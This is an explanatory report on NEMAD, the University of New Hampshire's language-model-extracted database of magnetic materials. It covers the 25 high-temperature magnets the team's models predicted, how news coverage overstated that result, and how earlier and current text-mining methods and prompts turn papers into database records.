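# NEMAD: the University of New Hampshire's AI-built database of magnetic materials and its 25 predicted high-temperature magnets

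## What did the University of New Hampshire team report?

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) is a public, searchable database of 67,573 entries on magnetic materials. Three researchers at the University of New Hampshire, Suman Itani, Yibo Zhang and Jiadong Zang, built it by using large language models (AI models trained on text) to extract reported measurements from scientific papers in a fixed format. They then trained separate prediction models on the collected data and ran them on compounds from another database, the Materials Project. The models predicted that 25 of these compounds would stay ferromagnetic, and so could act as magnets, above 500 kelvin (about 227 °C).

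The team hopes that a large collection of experimental data will help people find magnets without rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes the neodymium and dysprosium in the strongest permanent magnets. Electric cars and power generators depend on such magnets. In *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials*, the university's announcement of the work, Potier (2025) describes the metals as expensive, imported and increasingly difficult to obtain.

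Zang, a physics professor, conceived the project. Itani is Zang's doctoral student, and Zhang is a postdoctoral researcher in physics and chemistry. According to *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)* (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2024), Itani and Zhang built the database together, Itani developed the prediction models, and Zhang developed the website. The US Department of Energy funded the work through the Division of Materials Sciences and Engineering in its Office of Basic Energy Sciences.

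### Publication history

The team first posted the work as a preprint, a manuscript made public before journal publication, on 24 September 2024. They posted a heavily revised version, with changed figures, on 24 September 2025. "The northeast materials database for magnetic materials" appeared in *Nature Communications* 16, 9415, on 24 October 2025, and its figures match those of the revised preprint. Some accounts name the journal as *Nature*, which is a different journal from the same publisher.

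| | First version (September 2024) | Revised version (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the database | 26,706 | 67,573 |
| Ferromagnetic candidates, predicted above 500 K | 62 | 25 |
| Antiferromagnetic candidates, predicted above 100 K | 19 | 13 |

Both sets of figures are still in circulation. For example, a university poster by Itani, Zhang and Zang with the same title as the preprint contains the older figures.

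Part of the growth may come from a looser rule for including materials. For the first version, the team kept a chemical composition only if the paper also gave a temperature at which the material's magnetic order changes. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (2026), a later study that took its training data from NEMAD, describes a rule that requires only one magnetic property of any kind, and mentions historical sources alongside journal articles.

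The list of candidates shrank while the database more than doubled. The larger database may be part of the reason, because in the first version the team excluded every compound already in NEMAD before looking for candidates. Changes to the models or the selection criteria could also have shortened the list.

The university announced the work on 3 November 2025. Two days later, the Concord Monitor's *UNH A.I. hunts through massive database, finds new magnetic materials* (2025) reported it to local readers, largely in the university's own words.

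News sites covered the story again in February 2026, which made an earlier result look like a new discovery. On 8 February, SciTechDaily published *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2026), which reworded the November text but kept its quotations and numbers. The rewording made one claim stronger, changing "previously unrecognized" compounds to "previously unknown" ones, and made another much easier to defend. The November text says that no new permanent magnet has come from the many known magnetic compounds, while the SciTechDaily version says only that none has replaced rare-earth magnets in widespread use.

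A week later, Mahasenan (2026), in *AI Finds Dozens of New Heat‑Resistant Magnets*, described the 25 candidates as "dozens" of magnets. Mahasenan also reported the team as saying that the method could cut discovery times from years to weeks, but gave no source, and the university's announcement contains no such estimate. On 23 February, Aafreen (2026), in *Reducing Reliance On Rare Earth Magnets*, repeated the November material and attributed to Zhang a remark about digitising library holdings that the announcement attributes to Zang. None of these articles reported new measurements, new candidates or a new release of the database.

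### The 25 compounds in the announcement and in the abstract

Potier's announcement describes a database of 67,573 entries "including 25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures", but the abstract of the revised preprint supports a rather different claim.

The 25 candidates come from the Materials Project and are not among the 67,573 entries in NEMAD. NEMAD holds values that experimenters reported in papers. The team had no such values for the candidates, so a model had to predict them. In the first version of the paper, Itani and colleagues say they downloaded the compounds that the Materials Project marks as magnetic, removed those already in NEMAD, and then applied their models to the rest.

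The first version describes the candidates as still awaiting experimental verification, although "remain magnetic" also reads like a laboratory result. In that version, the best model that used only chemical composition missed the reported temperature by 62 K on average on compounds held back from training. A compound predicted to lose its magnetism at 520 K could easily lose it below 500 K, though one predicted to lose it at 1,000 K has plenty of room for error.

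Whether the compounds were "previously unrecognized" is harder to judge. The Materials Project already listed them and labelled them as magnetic, based on calculations. For the first version, the team kept only compounds on which their own classification agreed with the Materials Project's label, which left 602 ferromagnets and 237 antiferromagnets. So the models mainly added temperature predictions. A compound's absence from NEMAD also doesn't show that no laboratory had measured it before, because the first version drew only on Elsevier journals.

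Like the press office, Itani and colleagues described the work loosely, writing on their own poster that they had "identified new materials" with the models. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence scanned thousands of articles and created a huge database*, a popular account, correctly explains that the researchers ran their models on external databases to find candidates, and that NEMAD is meant to shorten the path to experiments, not to replace them.

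A smaller slip concerns the size of the database. The announcement gives it as 67,573 "entries", but the February retellings by SciTechDaily and Mahasenan give it as 67,573 magnetic materials. The first version's abstract also refers loosely to "26,706 magnetic materials". An entry is one row, which lists a chemical composition and the properties that one source reports for it, so several papers on the same material can each add a row. After preparing the first version's 26,706 entries for training, the team had 11,923 distinct ferromagnetic compositions and 5,389 antiferromagnetic ones. Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, likewise had to average duplicate measurements before using NEMAD's data.

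A database can have many more rows than materials. The New Hampshire group has since applied the same workflow to superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. In *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, Itani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 78,203 records for 19,058 different compositions, about four records each. They state in the abstract that their predicted candidates are unverified.

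### Magnetic order and temperature

Many atoms behave like tiny bar magnets. Physicists call the strength and direction of each one its magnetic moment. In a ferromagnet, the moments point in the same direction and their fields add up, so a whole piece of the material can act as a magnet. In an antiferromagnet, the moments are just as ordered, but neighbouring ones point in opposite directions and cancel out, so the material produces almost no field outside itself.

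Heat disrupts both ferromagnetic and antiferromagnetic order by agitating the magnetic moments. A ferromagnet loses its order at the Curie temperature, and an antiferromagnet at the Néel temperature. Above the Curie temperature, the moments still respond weakly to an outside field. *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials* notes that this behaviour, called paramagnetism, has limited practical use. Researchers therefore look for materials with high Curie temperatures.

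Iron, for example, has a Curie temperature of 1,043 K, or about 770 °C. Above that temperature, an iron nail glows red and a magnet will no longer hold it, but the attraction returns when the nail cools.

Physicists give these temperatures in kelvin. One kelvin is the same size as one degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, −273.15 °C, so subtracting 273 from a figure in kelvin gives the approximate temperature in Celsius. Room temperature is a little under 300 K. The team's cutoff for ferromagnets was 500 K, or about 227 °C. Its cutoff for antiferromagnets was 100 K, or about −173 °C, so a compound could exceed it and still lose its magnetic order well below room temperature.

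The 500 K threshold is well above a device's 300 K operating temperature because a ferromagnet weakens as it heats up towards its Curie temperature. Searches for practical materials commonly require a Curie temperature of at least 550 to 600 K, even for use at room temperature, so 500 K is, if anything, slightly lenient.

A good permanent magnet needs more than a high Curie temperature. It must also keep its magnetisation without an outside field and resist losing it. Iron's Curie temperature is well above 500 K, but an ordinary nail is a poor permanent magnet because quite a weak opposing field will demagnetise it. Hayadan makes the same reservation about the candidates, and adds mechanical stability and a reasonable production cost to the requirements. The models behind the list of 25 predicted whether a compound is ferromagnetic and up to what temperature, so the list is evidence only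 for those properties.

The rare earths are scandium, yttrium and the fifteen elements from lanthanum to lutetium. A magnet "without rare earths" contains none of these, but it can still contain a costly metal such as rhodium, as some of the first version's candidates do.

### Language models, calculated data and error rates

The team used two kinds of AI, which news coverage tends to merge. It used one kind, large language models, to extract information from papers. A language model learns patterns from a very large body of text and can then answer questions about a passage it is given. *Autogenerating a Domain-Specific Question-Answering Data Set to Enable High-Performing Language Models*, a paper on language models for the study of magnets, gives an example with two questions: first, which material does this passage concern (iron), and then, what is that material's Curie temperature (1,043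 K)? Answers in a fixed format can go straight into a database.

The New Hampshire team used existing language models rather than training them. For the first version they wrote instructions for OpenAI's GPT models, so the statement in Potier's SciTechDaily version that they "trained an artificial intelligence system to read" papers is misleading. They did train much smaller statistical models, which predict a magnetic type or a temperature from a chemical formula. These smaller models produced the 25 candidates.

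The candidates come from the Materials Project, which, unlike NEMAD, contains mostly calculated data. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched it in 2011, and it now has more than 650,000 registered users (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Its main tool is density functional theory (Berkeley Lab, 2025), the standard method for calculating a material's properties from quantum mechanics. The method makes the problem manageable by using the overall density of electrons in a material, whereas an exact treatment would have to follow every electron's interaction with every other.

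Such calculations can give Curie temperatures directly, without measurements collected from papers, but not dependably. Burganova and colleagues point out that small changes in a calculation's settings may shift the predicted ordering temperature substantially, especially in materials whose electrons interact strongly. Itani and colleagues cite this unreliability as a reason for training their models on experimental reports.

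Automated extraction introduces its own errors, which are measured by precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of items in the sources that the program extracted. For example, Kelly and Cole (2025) at the University of Cambridge, in *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures auto-generated with ChemDataExtractor*, used an older kind of text-mining software to collect 56,037 records of these temperatures from 108,181 articles, and measured a precision of 72% and a recall of 61%. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, roughly 40,000 of the records are right and 16,000 are wrong, and the software missed some 26,000 other values in the articles.

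A program that recorded values only from the most plainly worded sentences might make hardly any mistakes and still miss most of the data, giving it high precision but low recall. To estimate precision, someone picks entries from the database and looks each one up in its paper. That check doesn't measure recall, which requires someone to start from the papers, list every value in them, and count how many are missing from the database.

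## Why build a magnet database from published papers?

Physicists can calculate many properties of a crystal without making it, and large projects do so for tens of thousands of compounds. But *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery* (Schoener, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale density functional theory calculations cannot reliably give ordering temperatures or magnetic anisotropy (the energy that ties a material's magnetisation to particular crystal directions). Both are among the properties that matter most in a magnet. Experimenters have measured them for many materials, but most of the results are scattered across separate journal articles.

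### The limits of calculation

Density functional theory would be exact if anyone knew the correct formula for the part of the energy that depends on how electrons avoid one another. Every practical calculation approximates this part. The usual approximations work well when electrons spread over many atoms, but badly when electrons crowd into tight shells around single atoms and repel each other strongly. Many magnetic oxides have such electrons, and so do the rare earths, in their 4f shells. Researchers can correct for the repulsion by adding an energy penalty, but they have to choose its size.

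A Curie temperature takes several more steps, because the basic calculation describes a material at absolute zero. Researchers first look for the ground state, the arrangement of magnetic moments with the lowest energy. They then calculate how strongly each pair of moments favours pointing the same way, and put those interactions into a simplified model that treats the moments as arrows. The quickest way to get a temperature from the model, the mean-field approximation, replaces a moment's neighbours with their average:

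*k*T = (2/3)J

Here T is the Curie temperature, J is the sum of one magnetic moment's interactions with all the others, and *k* is the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy. For a Curie temperature of 500 K, J is about 0.065 electronvolts, while a chemical bond typically has an energy of several electronvolts. An error of just 0.01 electronvolts in J shifts the predicted temperature by nearly 80 K.

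The mean-field formula also tends to overestimate the Curie temperature, especially when each magnetic atom has few magnetic neighbours. Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly reorients the moments at random for a given temperature, reduces this error but still depends on the calculated interactions. Belot, Taufour and colleagues (2023) write in *Machine learning predictions of high-Curie-temperature materials* that the combined uncertainty is often so severe that blind predictions for unknown compounds are "almost impossible to make".

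In *Predicting the Curie temperature of magnetic materials with automated calculations* (2024), Brännvall, Persson and colleagues at Linköping University compared the energy of the ordered crystal with that of the same crystal with its moments pointing in random directions, which let them skip the pairwise interactions. They fitted the method's constants to 32 known magnets, and their best version missed the measured Curie temperatures by about 126 K on average. The best formula-only model from the first version of NEMAD missed by 62 K, but on different compounds, so the comparison is rough.

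For most compounds in the Materials Project, even the magnetic ground state is uncertain. According to its documentation page *Magnetic Properties*, the project has historically started every calculation with all the moments parallel, because trying every possible arrangement would take too much computation. The moments can settle into a different order during the calculation, but they are more likely to stay ferromagnetic, even if the real material is not. The Materials Project therefore says that, for most materials, its magnetic label describes the calculated order and is "not a prediction" of the true one. The exceptions are several thousand magnetic oxides, for which it has compared different arrangements.

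Horton, Montoya and colleagues (2019), in *High-throughput prediction*, tested that kind of comparison on 64 well-studied magnetic materials, calculating more than 500 arrangements. They found the exact measured order in just over 60% of the materials and correctly predicted some order other than ferromagnetism in 95%. None of the 64 was a simple ferromagnet, so the test did not measure how often the method would misclassify one. The search also takes too much computation to be practical for complex or low-symmetry crystals, according to *Learning Magnetic Order Classification from Large-Scale Materials Databases* (2025).

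The project's method has a ferromagnetic starting point and favours ferromagnetic labels. Itani and colleagues required these labels to match their own classification of NEMAD's candidates, so a match is weaker evidence for a ferromagnet than for an antiferromagnet.

### Collections made by hand

MAGNDATA, a hand-curated collection on the Bilbao Crystallographic Server, records the measured magnetic order of each material. Each entry gives the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit, the positions of its atoms, and the size and direction of their magnetic moments. Researchers usually determine the moments by scattering neutrons from a sample, which is slow. *Universal Magnetic Structure Prediction from Atomic Coordinates with Near-Experimental Accuracy* (2026) counts 2,348 published structures in the collection. By contrast, the main database of inorganic crystal structures lists tens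 of thousands of compounds with magnetic ions, according to *Magnetic Structures Database from Symmetry-aided High-Throughput Calculations* (2026).

Most of the materials in MAGNDATA are antiferromagnets, as Schoener and colleagues point out, so it is a poor place to look for permanent magnets. Itani and colleagues add that it covers few properties and was designed for looking up one material at a time.

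Researchers who wanted to predict Curie temperatures therefore compiled their own tables. *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials* lists several. One covered about 60 compounds from a single alloy family, another covered 108 alloys of a transition metal with a rare earth, and a third covered 1,749 intermetallic compounds but no oxides. Belot and colleagues used the two largest tables they could find, with 2,557 and 3,194 compounds. These two shared 1,189 compounds, so together they covered about 4,560 different ones.

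Their results show why a few thousand compounds were not enough. A model trained on part of the first table had an average error of 69 K on the rest of that table and 90 K on the second. The first table also contained few high-temperature magnets. Only 15% of its compounds had Curie temperatures above 600 K, while 38% were below 100 K. When the model had no similar compound to learn from, its predictions were closer to the training average of 293 K, so it tended to underestimate the Curie temperatures of the magnets people were looking for. Belot and colleagues estimated that cutting the average error to 50 K would take nearly three times as much data.

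By August 2024, a month before the NEMAD preprint, *Machine-Learning Prediction of Curie Temperature from Chemical Compositions of Ferromagnetic Materials* had compiled about 35,000 reported Curie temperatures, largely from existing tables and databases. It paired them only with chemical compositions, because published values often lack full details of the crystal structure.

### Text mining with rules and examples

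*Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction* (Court and Cole, 2018) describes the first large magnetic database built automatically. Court and Cole used ChemDataExtractor, a text-mining toolkit for chemistry, to extract 39,822 records from 68,078 articles. The software divides an article into sentences and words, labels the chemical names, and compares each sentence with patterns written by a programmer. A simple pattern might consist of "Curie temperature", a phrase such as "was determined to be", a number and a unit.

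Such rules are limited because authors can word the same fact in many ways. Kelly and Cole spent weeks refining a set of rules against roughly 1,800 papers and still found cases they could not fix. Their rules could handle "Tc = 30 K" but not "Tc=30 K", which has no spaces around the equals sign.

Court and Cole added Snowball, an algorithm that learns patterns from examples, to handle varied wording. They collected 870 correct examples by hand from 400 articles, each made up of a compound, a type of temperature, a number and a unit. Snowball then found the sentences containing those examples, grouped the ones with similar wording, and turned each group into a template. From a sentence stating that BiFeO₃ and LaFeO₃ have Néel temperatures of 640 and 750 K respectively, it could derive a template that matches the compounds with the numbers in order.

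Each template receives a score, c, equal to the share of its matches with the example sentences that were correct. When a new sentence resembles one or more templates, the program calculates its confidence as:

confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁s₁)(1 − c₂s₂)…

where s is the similarity between the sentence and a template, from 0 to 1. Suppose a template has a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.9. Alone, it gives a confidence of 0.63, which falls short of the 0.8 that Court and Cole required. Two such templates give 0.86, and the program accepts the record.

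Snowball's 1,350 records had a precision of 82%, but the hand-written rules produced the other 38,472, and Court and Cole put the precision of those rules at 66%. They measured 73% precision for the whole database by checking 200 random records, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Since the rules supplied nearly all the records, the true figure may be closer to 66%. The software also missed 44% of the values in a test set of 50 articles.

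Papers that describe several materials cause many of the errors. An author may write a general formula such as BaₓMn₁₋ₓO₃ and then give a temperature "for x=0.9", or name a compound once and then call it "(1)". Court and Cole wrote extra rules for both cases. But Snowball handles one sentence at a time, so it cannot connect a compound with a temperature in the next paragraph. It also cannot use a table, where the compound may be at the start of a row, the property at the top of a column and the unit in the caption. Tables need their own rules, and their layouts vary as much as sentences do.

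Another problem is that the same term can mean different things. "Tc" can also refer to the temperature at which a material stops superconducting, and some materials have a Curie temperature that concerns electric order rather than magnetism. Bismuth ferrite, BiFeO₃, appears in 920 records in the 2018 database, and Court and Cole cite its average Curie temperature of 1,097 K as evidence that the data are sound. That figure matches the accepted temperature at which bismuth ferrite loses its electric order, but the compound is an antiferromagnet with a Néel temperature of about 644 K. Someone searching the database for heat-resistant ferromagnets could easily pick it by mistake.

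Kelly and Cole rebuilt the dataset in December 2025, using a second version of Snowball for every record. The new dataset is larger, but after seven years of development, precision was about the same, at 72%, and recall had risen only from 56% to 61%. The main gain was convenience, since the new Snowball came already trained on sentences about semiconductors and took minutes to set up. On the same 230 papers, it had 11% higher precision than their hand-written rules but 14% lower recall.

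They also had to remove records with negative temperatures in kelvin, which are impossible for a real Curie temperature. Most came from the "paramagnetic Curie temperature", a different quantity that researchers get by fitting measurements taken above the ordering temperature. This quantity can also be positive, and their filter would miss those records.

The 2018 dataset contains 17,097 different compounds and the 2025 dataset contains 18,819, but only 3,740 appear in both. Some of the difference arises because the datasets drew on different publishers and articles, but with recall around 60%, each must also lack many compounds that were in its own sources.

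### Text mining with a fine-tuned language model

Gilligan, Cobelli and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin replaced the written rules with BERT, a language model from 2018, in *A rule-free workflow for the automated generation of databases from scientific literature* (2023). They fine-tuned several copies, training each one further on a small set of labelled examples. The first searched some 180,000 papers and picked out about 55,000 sentences likely to contain a Curie temperature. The second marked the compounds and temperatures in those sentences, and the third matched them when a sentence had several. The resulting database has 3,518 compounds, although Itani and colleagues give the number as 3,613.

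Matching compounds to temperatures was the hardest step. Gilligan and colleagues compared their data with a hand-made reference set, using the 262 compounds that also appeared in the 2018 Cambridge dataset. Their temperatures differed from the reference by 50 K on average, against 48 K for the Cambridge data. When they dropped the third model, which did the matching, and paired every compound in a sentence with every temperature, the average error rose only to 52 K, so the model had contributed very little. Most of the extracted temperatures were either right or unrelated to the true value. Both automatic datasets also had a suspicious cluster of values near 300 K, perhaps because authors often mention room temperature in the same sentence as a compound.

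The BERT system extracted nothing from tables, which supplied much of the hand-made reference set. Still, combining the BERT and Cambridge data, for a total of 7,052 compounds, reduced the average error on the 262 shared compounds to 38 K. A prediction model trained on the combined data had an average error of 118 K, slightly lower than the 126 K for one trained on the BERT data alone.

### The missing properties

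| Collection | Method | Size | Main contents | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGNDATA | By hand | 2,348 structures (2026) | Atomic positions, magnetic moments | – |
| Tables used by Belot and colleagues | Existing experimental data | 2,557 and 3,194 compounds | Curie temperatures | – |
| Court and Cole | Rules, with some Snowball | 39,822 records | Curie and Néel temperatures | 73% |
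| Gilligan and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT | 3,518 compounds | Curie temperatures | – |
| Kelly and Cole | Snowball, second version | 56,037 records | Curie and Néel temperatures | 72% |
| NEMAD, first version | GPT models | 26,706 entries | Temperatures, crystal structure, coercivity, magnetisation | 97% |

The 2018 Cambridge dataset and the BERT dataset contained many temperatures, but buyers of permanent magnets also need to know the magnetisation and the coercivity, which is the opposing field needed to demagnetise the material. Coercivity depends partly on the size and arrangement of the grains in a particular sample, so a calculation on a perfect crystal cannot give it. *Data‐Driven Materials Science for Energy‐Sustainable Applications* makes the general point that large-scale calculations of electrons give only atomic-level properties, while text mining can collect measurements at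 any length scale.

Other groups had collected more than temperature data, but for narrower purposes. *Enhancing Magnetocaloric Material Discovery* (2024), for example, used GPT to collect 6,615 entries from abstracts, all on materials that heat up or cool down as a magnetic field changes.

Itani and colleagues wanted one database that combined ordering temperatures with crystal structure, coercivity, magnetisation and several other magnetic properties. They also wrote that designers of permanent magnets need to know a material's magnetic anisotropy, but the first version of NEMAD has no column for it. Its other columns are often empty because a paper may report one property without the others. *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* selected records from the public database to study soft magnets, which are easy to magnetise and demagnetise, and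 only 1,736 gave both a Curie temperature and a coercivity.

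## How do language models turn a paper into database entries?

The New Hampshire group used language models for only one stage of the work. Ordinary scripts found the articles, downloaded them and stripped out the formatting. A language model then received the text with a written instruction, called a prompt, and returned the materials and their properties in a fixed format. The group first tried this on a single journal. For NEMAD they kept most of the method but changed how much of each article they gave the model, which seems to have mattered more than any other change.

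### The pilot system

In a pilot described in *GPTArticleExtractor*, Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024) processed 22,120 articles published in the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials* between 2000 and 2023. They requested each article from the publisher, Elsevier, by its digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code for a publication. Elsevier supplies articles as XML, a text format with labels that mark the title, each paragraph and each table cell. With a PDF, software has to guess this structure, because the file mostly records where characters sit on a page.

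Each article then went through five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 received the title and abstract, and answered "True" or "False" to whether this was a research study about materials.
2. If the answer was "True", a script cut the article into chunks of 500 tokens and converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A similarity search picked the five chunks closest to each of four questions. These asked about the compounds studied, their magnetic transition temperatures, their crystal structure and their space group (the standard label for a crystal's symmetry).
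4. GPT-3.5 answered each question from its five chunks.
5. GPT-4 received the title, the abstract and GPT-3.5's answers, and merged them into one structured record.

Cost explains the use of two models. Zhang and colleagues quote prices of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 0.2 cents for GPT-3.5. If all 22,120 articles were 6,000 words long, or about 8,000 tokens each, processing them would have cost over $10,000 with GPT-4 and about $350 with GPT-3.5.

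A weakness of this arrangement was that GPT-4, the better model, worked from the title, the abstract and the weaker model's summaries, without the body of the article. It was also instructed to treat the title and abstract as the primary sources. The question about temperatures didn't cover which compound each one belonged to, so for a paper about several compounds, GPT-4 might receive a list of compounds and a list of temperatures with little to show how they matched.

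### Tokens, vectors and similarity search

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Foppiano, Lambard and colleagues estimate in *Mining experimental data from materials science literature with large language models* (2024) that 1,000 tokens is about 750 English words, so a 500-token chunk is about 375 words. Chemical formulas take more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length, because a formula such as Nd₂Fe₁₄B usually breaks into several tokens.

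A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When Foppiano and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo's was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Most research articles are longer than that, so the group could not have given them to the model whole, even with unlimited money. Five chunks come to 2,500 tokens, which leaves room for the question and the answer.

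The software uses the vectors to choose chunks relevant to a question, even when the question and the chunks use different words. A separate model, trained on large amounts of text, assigns similar vectors, or lists of numbers, to words or passages that appear in similar contexts. In *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning and Large Language Models*, Sundaram, Prusty and Batra (2026) describe an earlier project that learned word vectors from about 3.3 million materials science abstracts. Subtracting the vector for NiFe (a ferromagnet) from the one for "ferromagnetic" and adding the one for IrMn (an antiferromagnet) gave a result close to the vector for "antiferromagnetic", although nobody had given the program any rules of chemistry or magnetism.

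The pilot measured closeness by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions:

d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers in the question's vector, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those in the chunk's. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. A question about Curie temperatures has the vector (0.9, 0.2), a chunk that reports a Curie temperature has (0.8, 0.3), and a chunk about furnace settings has (0.2, 0.9). The chunks' distances from the question are 0.14 and 0.99, so the search ranks the first chunk higher. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with Facebook AI Similarity Search (FAISS), a software library that finds the nearest vectors quickly.

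The search finds passages on the right topic, but they may not contain the answer. An introductory paragraph on why Curie temperatures matter could easily match the question more closely than a terse line such as "T_C = 710 K for x = 0.5". The later steps receive only the five chosen chunks, so even a good model can't recover information outside them.

### What the pilot found and missed

The pilot flagged 4,639 articles, about a fifth of the total, as reporting magnetic materials. Zhang and colleagues compared the extracted records with the original articles by hand and sorted them as follows:

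| Result of the manual check | Share of flagged articles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and transition temperature both present | 44.5% | 2,060 |
| Temperature only | 20.4% | 950 |
| Structure only | 15.5% | 720 |
| Theoretical papers only | 2.8% | 130 |
| Irrelevant | 16.8% | 780 |

The finished database has 2,035 entries, slightly fewer than the 44.5% would give. The irrelevant group included materials that aren't magnetic. This may be partly because the screening question was only whether an article was about materials, with no mention of magnetism.

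Theoretical papers are a problem because a simulated Curie temperature looks the same as a measured one in a table. None of the pilot's prompts covered the difference, and people had to remove the records that came from theoretical papers. For a later database of thermoelectric materials, which convert heat into electricity, the group used the same workflow but added a true-or-false field for experimental data (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2025, *Large Language Model-Driven Database for Thermoelectric Materials*). About a third of the records in that database did not come from experimental papers.

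Zhang and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 83.2% for the algorithm, which is 100% minus the 16.8% of flagged articles that were irrelevant. It therefore counts records with half their data missing as successes, along with theoretical papers, which the team discarded. Only 44% of the flagged articles produced a usable entry. The 83.2% figure also doesn't measure how often the model copied a temperature correctly or matched it to the right compound. The manual check should have caught such mistakes in the 2,035 finished entries, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many values they corrected.

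The figure also leaves out the usable articles that the system missed. To estimate how many there were, Zhang and colleagues picked 100 unflagged articles at random and found that 13 met the criteria for the database. If that rate holds for all 17,481 unflagged articles, the pilot missed about 2,270 usable ones, more than it found. Because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,400 to 3,700. Recall was therefore probably around 50%, and perhaps as low as 36%. The older Cambridge tools had a recall of 56% to 61%, but those figures count individual values rather than articles.

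Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses partly to the relevant sentences, which were often long and complicated. A cut at 500 tokens could split one, leaving the compound in one chunk and its temperature in the next. They add that many temperatures appeared only in tables or images, which the model could not interpret in the form it received them. These explanations apply only to articles that passed the first screening, because an article rejected on its title and abstract was never split into chunks. The published figures don't show how many misses occurred at each stage.

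The manual check also removed a disproportionate number of articles from before about 2012. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model works better on recent papers. Older papers may also have given fewer structural details, which would have left their records incomplete even if the model extracted everything they reported. The pilot excluded articles from before 2000 because many are available only as PDFs.

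### Whole articles in place of chunks

For the first version of NEMAD, the team searched journal websites for "ferromagnetic", "anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel", and collected 40,000 DOIs. On their poster about the same 26,706 entries, Itani and colleagues put the number at more than 50,000, all from Elsevier. The papers were candidates for extraction, and many would have contained no usable measurement.

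The team downloaded the articles as XML and wrote a parser, a program that picks out the useful parts of a structured file. The parser saved each article's DOI, title, abstract and body as plain text and kept the contents of tables, where authors often put their measurements when they study several samples. This method could not capture values that appear only in graphs.

They began with the pilot's method of selecting chunks, but when an article covered several materials, the chosen chunks sometimes left out some of them or their properties. The method also worked poorly for formulas containing a variable, such as Fe₅₋ₓCoₓSiB₂, where x is the amount of iron replaced with cobalt. A search for the five closest chunks can easily return a table of results without the formula or the values of x.

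OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, enough for several long articles. The team dropped the similarity search and gave the model all of each paper except the introduction and reference list. They judged the new output more complete, more precise and better organised. With the formula, the values of x and the table in the same input, the model could produce a separate record for each composition.

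Tests by Foppiano and colleagues help explain why this suited the newer models. The team gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo two tasks on scientific text: finding the names of materials and properties, and linking those that belong together. The GPT models were no better at finding materials than SciBERT, a much smaller model trained on scientific papers, and examples in the prompt helped only a little. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did beat a rule-based program at linking when given a couple of examples. The tests on materials used papers about superconductors, and GPT-4o came later, so the results may not apply exactly. But they suggest that the pilot wasted GPT-4's main strength, linking, by having GPT-3.5 separate the compounds from the temperatures first.

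Leaving out the introduction probably prevents some errors, because introductions are full of other people's materials and measurements. But Sundaram and colleagues point out that a paper may define an abbreviation in its introduction and then use it in a table, and a model that receives only the table has to interpret the abbreviation without its definition.

The prompts changed along with the input. The team read articles from a range of journals to learn how authors report each property, and based the instructions on what they found. For chemical composition, they asked the model for exact formulas, noted that some would contain variable proportions, and told it to include any values given for the variable.

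The prompt also contained one example of the desired output, a technique called one-shot prompting. A script that loads records into a database needs the same labels every time, but without an example, the model might label a value "Curie temperature" for one article and "Tc" for the next, or answer in a full sentence. A language model continues the text it has received, so it is much more likely to use particular labels in a particular order after seeing an example that does. The format is usually JSON, which pairs each label with its value. Not every model could produce JSON reliably in early 2024, which is partly why Foppiano and colleagues left open-source models out of their tests.

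After the team discarded the compositions without a transition temperature, 26,706 entries remained, or about 67 for every 100 DOIs on the list. The pilot had produced about 9 entries for every 100 articles, but it also required structural information. Without that requirement, it would have produced about 14. Much of the remaining difference must come from the tables, the separate records for each composition, and a keyword search that favoured articles about magnetic order.

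People checked every entry in the pilot's database, but for the larger NEMAD database the team instead measured accuracy on a sample of 200 records.

### An example with two alloys

Suppose an article contains the following passage, which is invented, along with its numbers:

> We prepared Fe₅₋ₓCoₓSiB₂ by arc melting, with x = 0 (sample A) and x = 0.5 (sample B). Both samples are tetragonal, with space group I4/mcm. Table 1 lists their magnetic properties.

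Several pages later comes the table:

| Sample | T_C (°C) | H_c (Oe) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 510 | 90 |
| B | 440 | 120 |

H_c is the coercivity, and the oersted (Oe) is a unit of magnetic field. The parser turns the table into lines of plain text, so the last row becomes something like "B, 440, 120", which is no longer visibly connected to a compound, a property or a unit.

A suitable prompt would ask for every magnetic material in the article, with its exact composition, transition temperatures, coercivity and crystal structure. It would tell the model to substitute any values given for a variable, and to leave a field empty if the article doesn't report it. It would end with a sample record for some other material, to fix the labels. For sample B, the model should then return something like this:

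```
{
  "composition": "Fe4.5Co0.5SiB2",
  "curie_temperature": "440 °C",
  "neel_temperature": null,
  "coercivity": "120 Oe",
  "crystal_structure": "tetragonal",
  "space_group": "I4/mcm"
}
```

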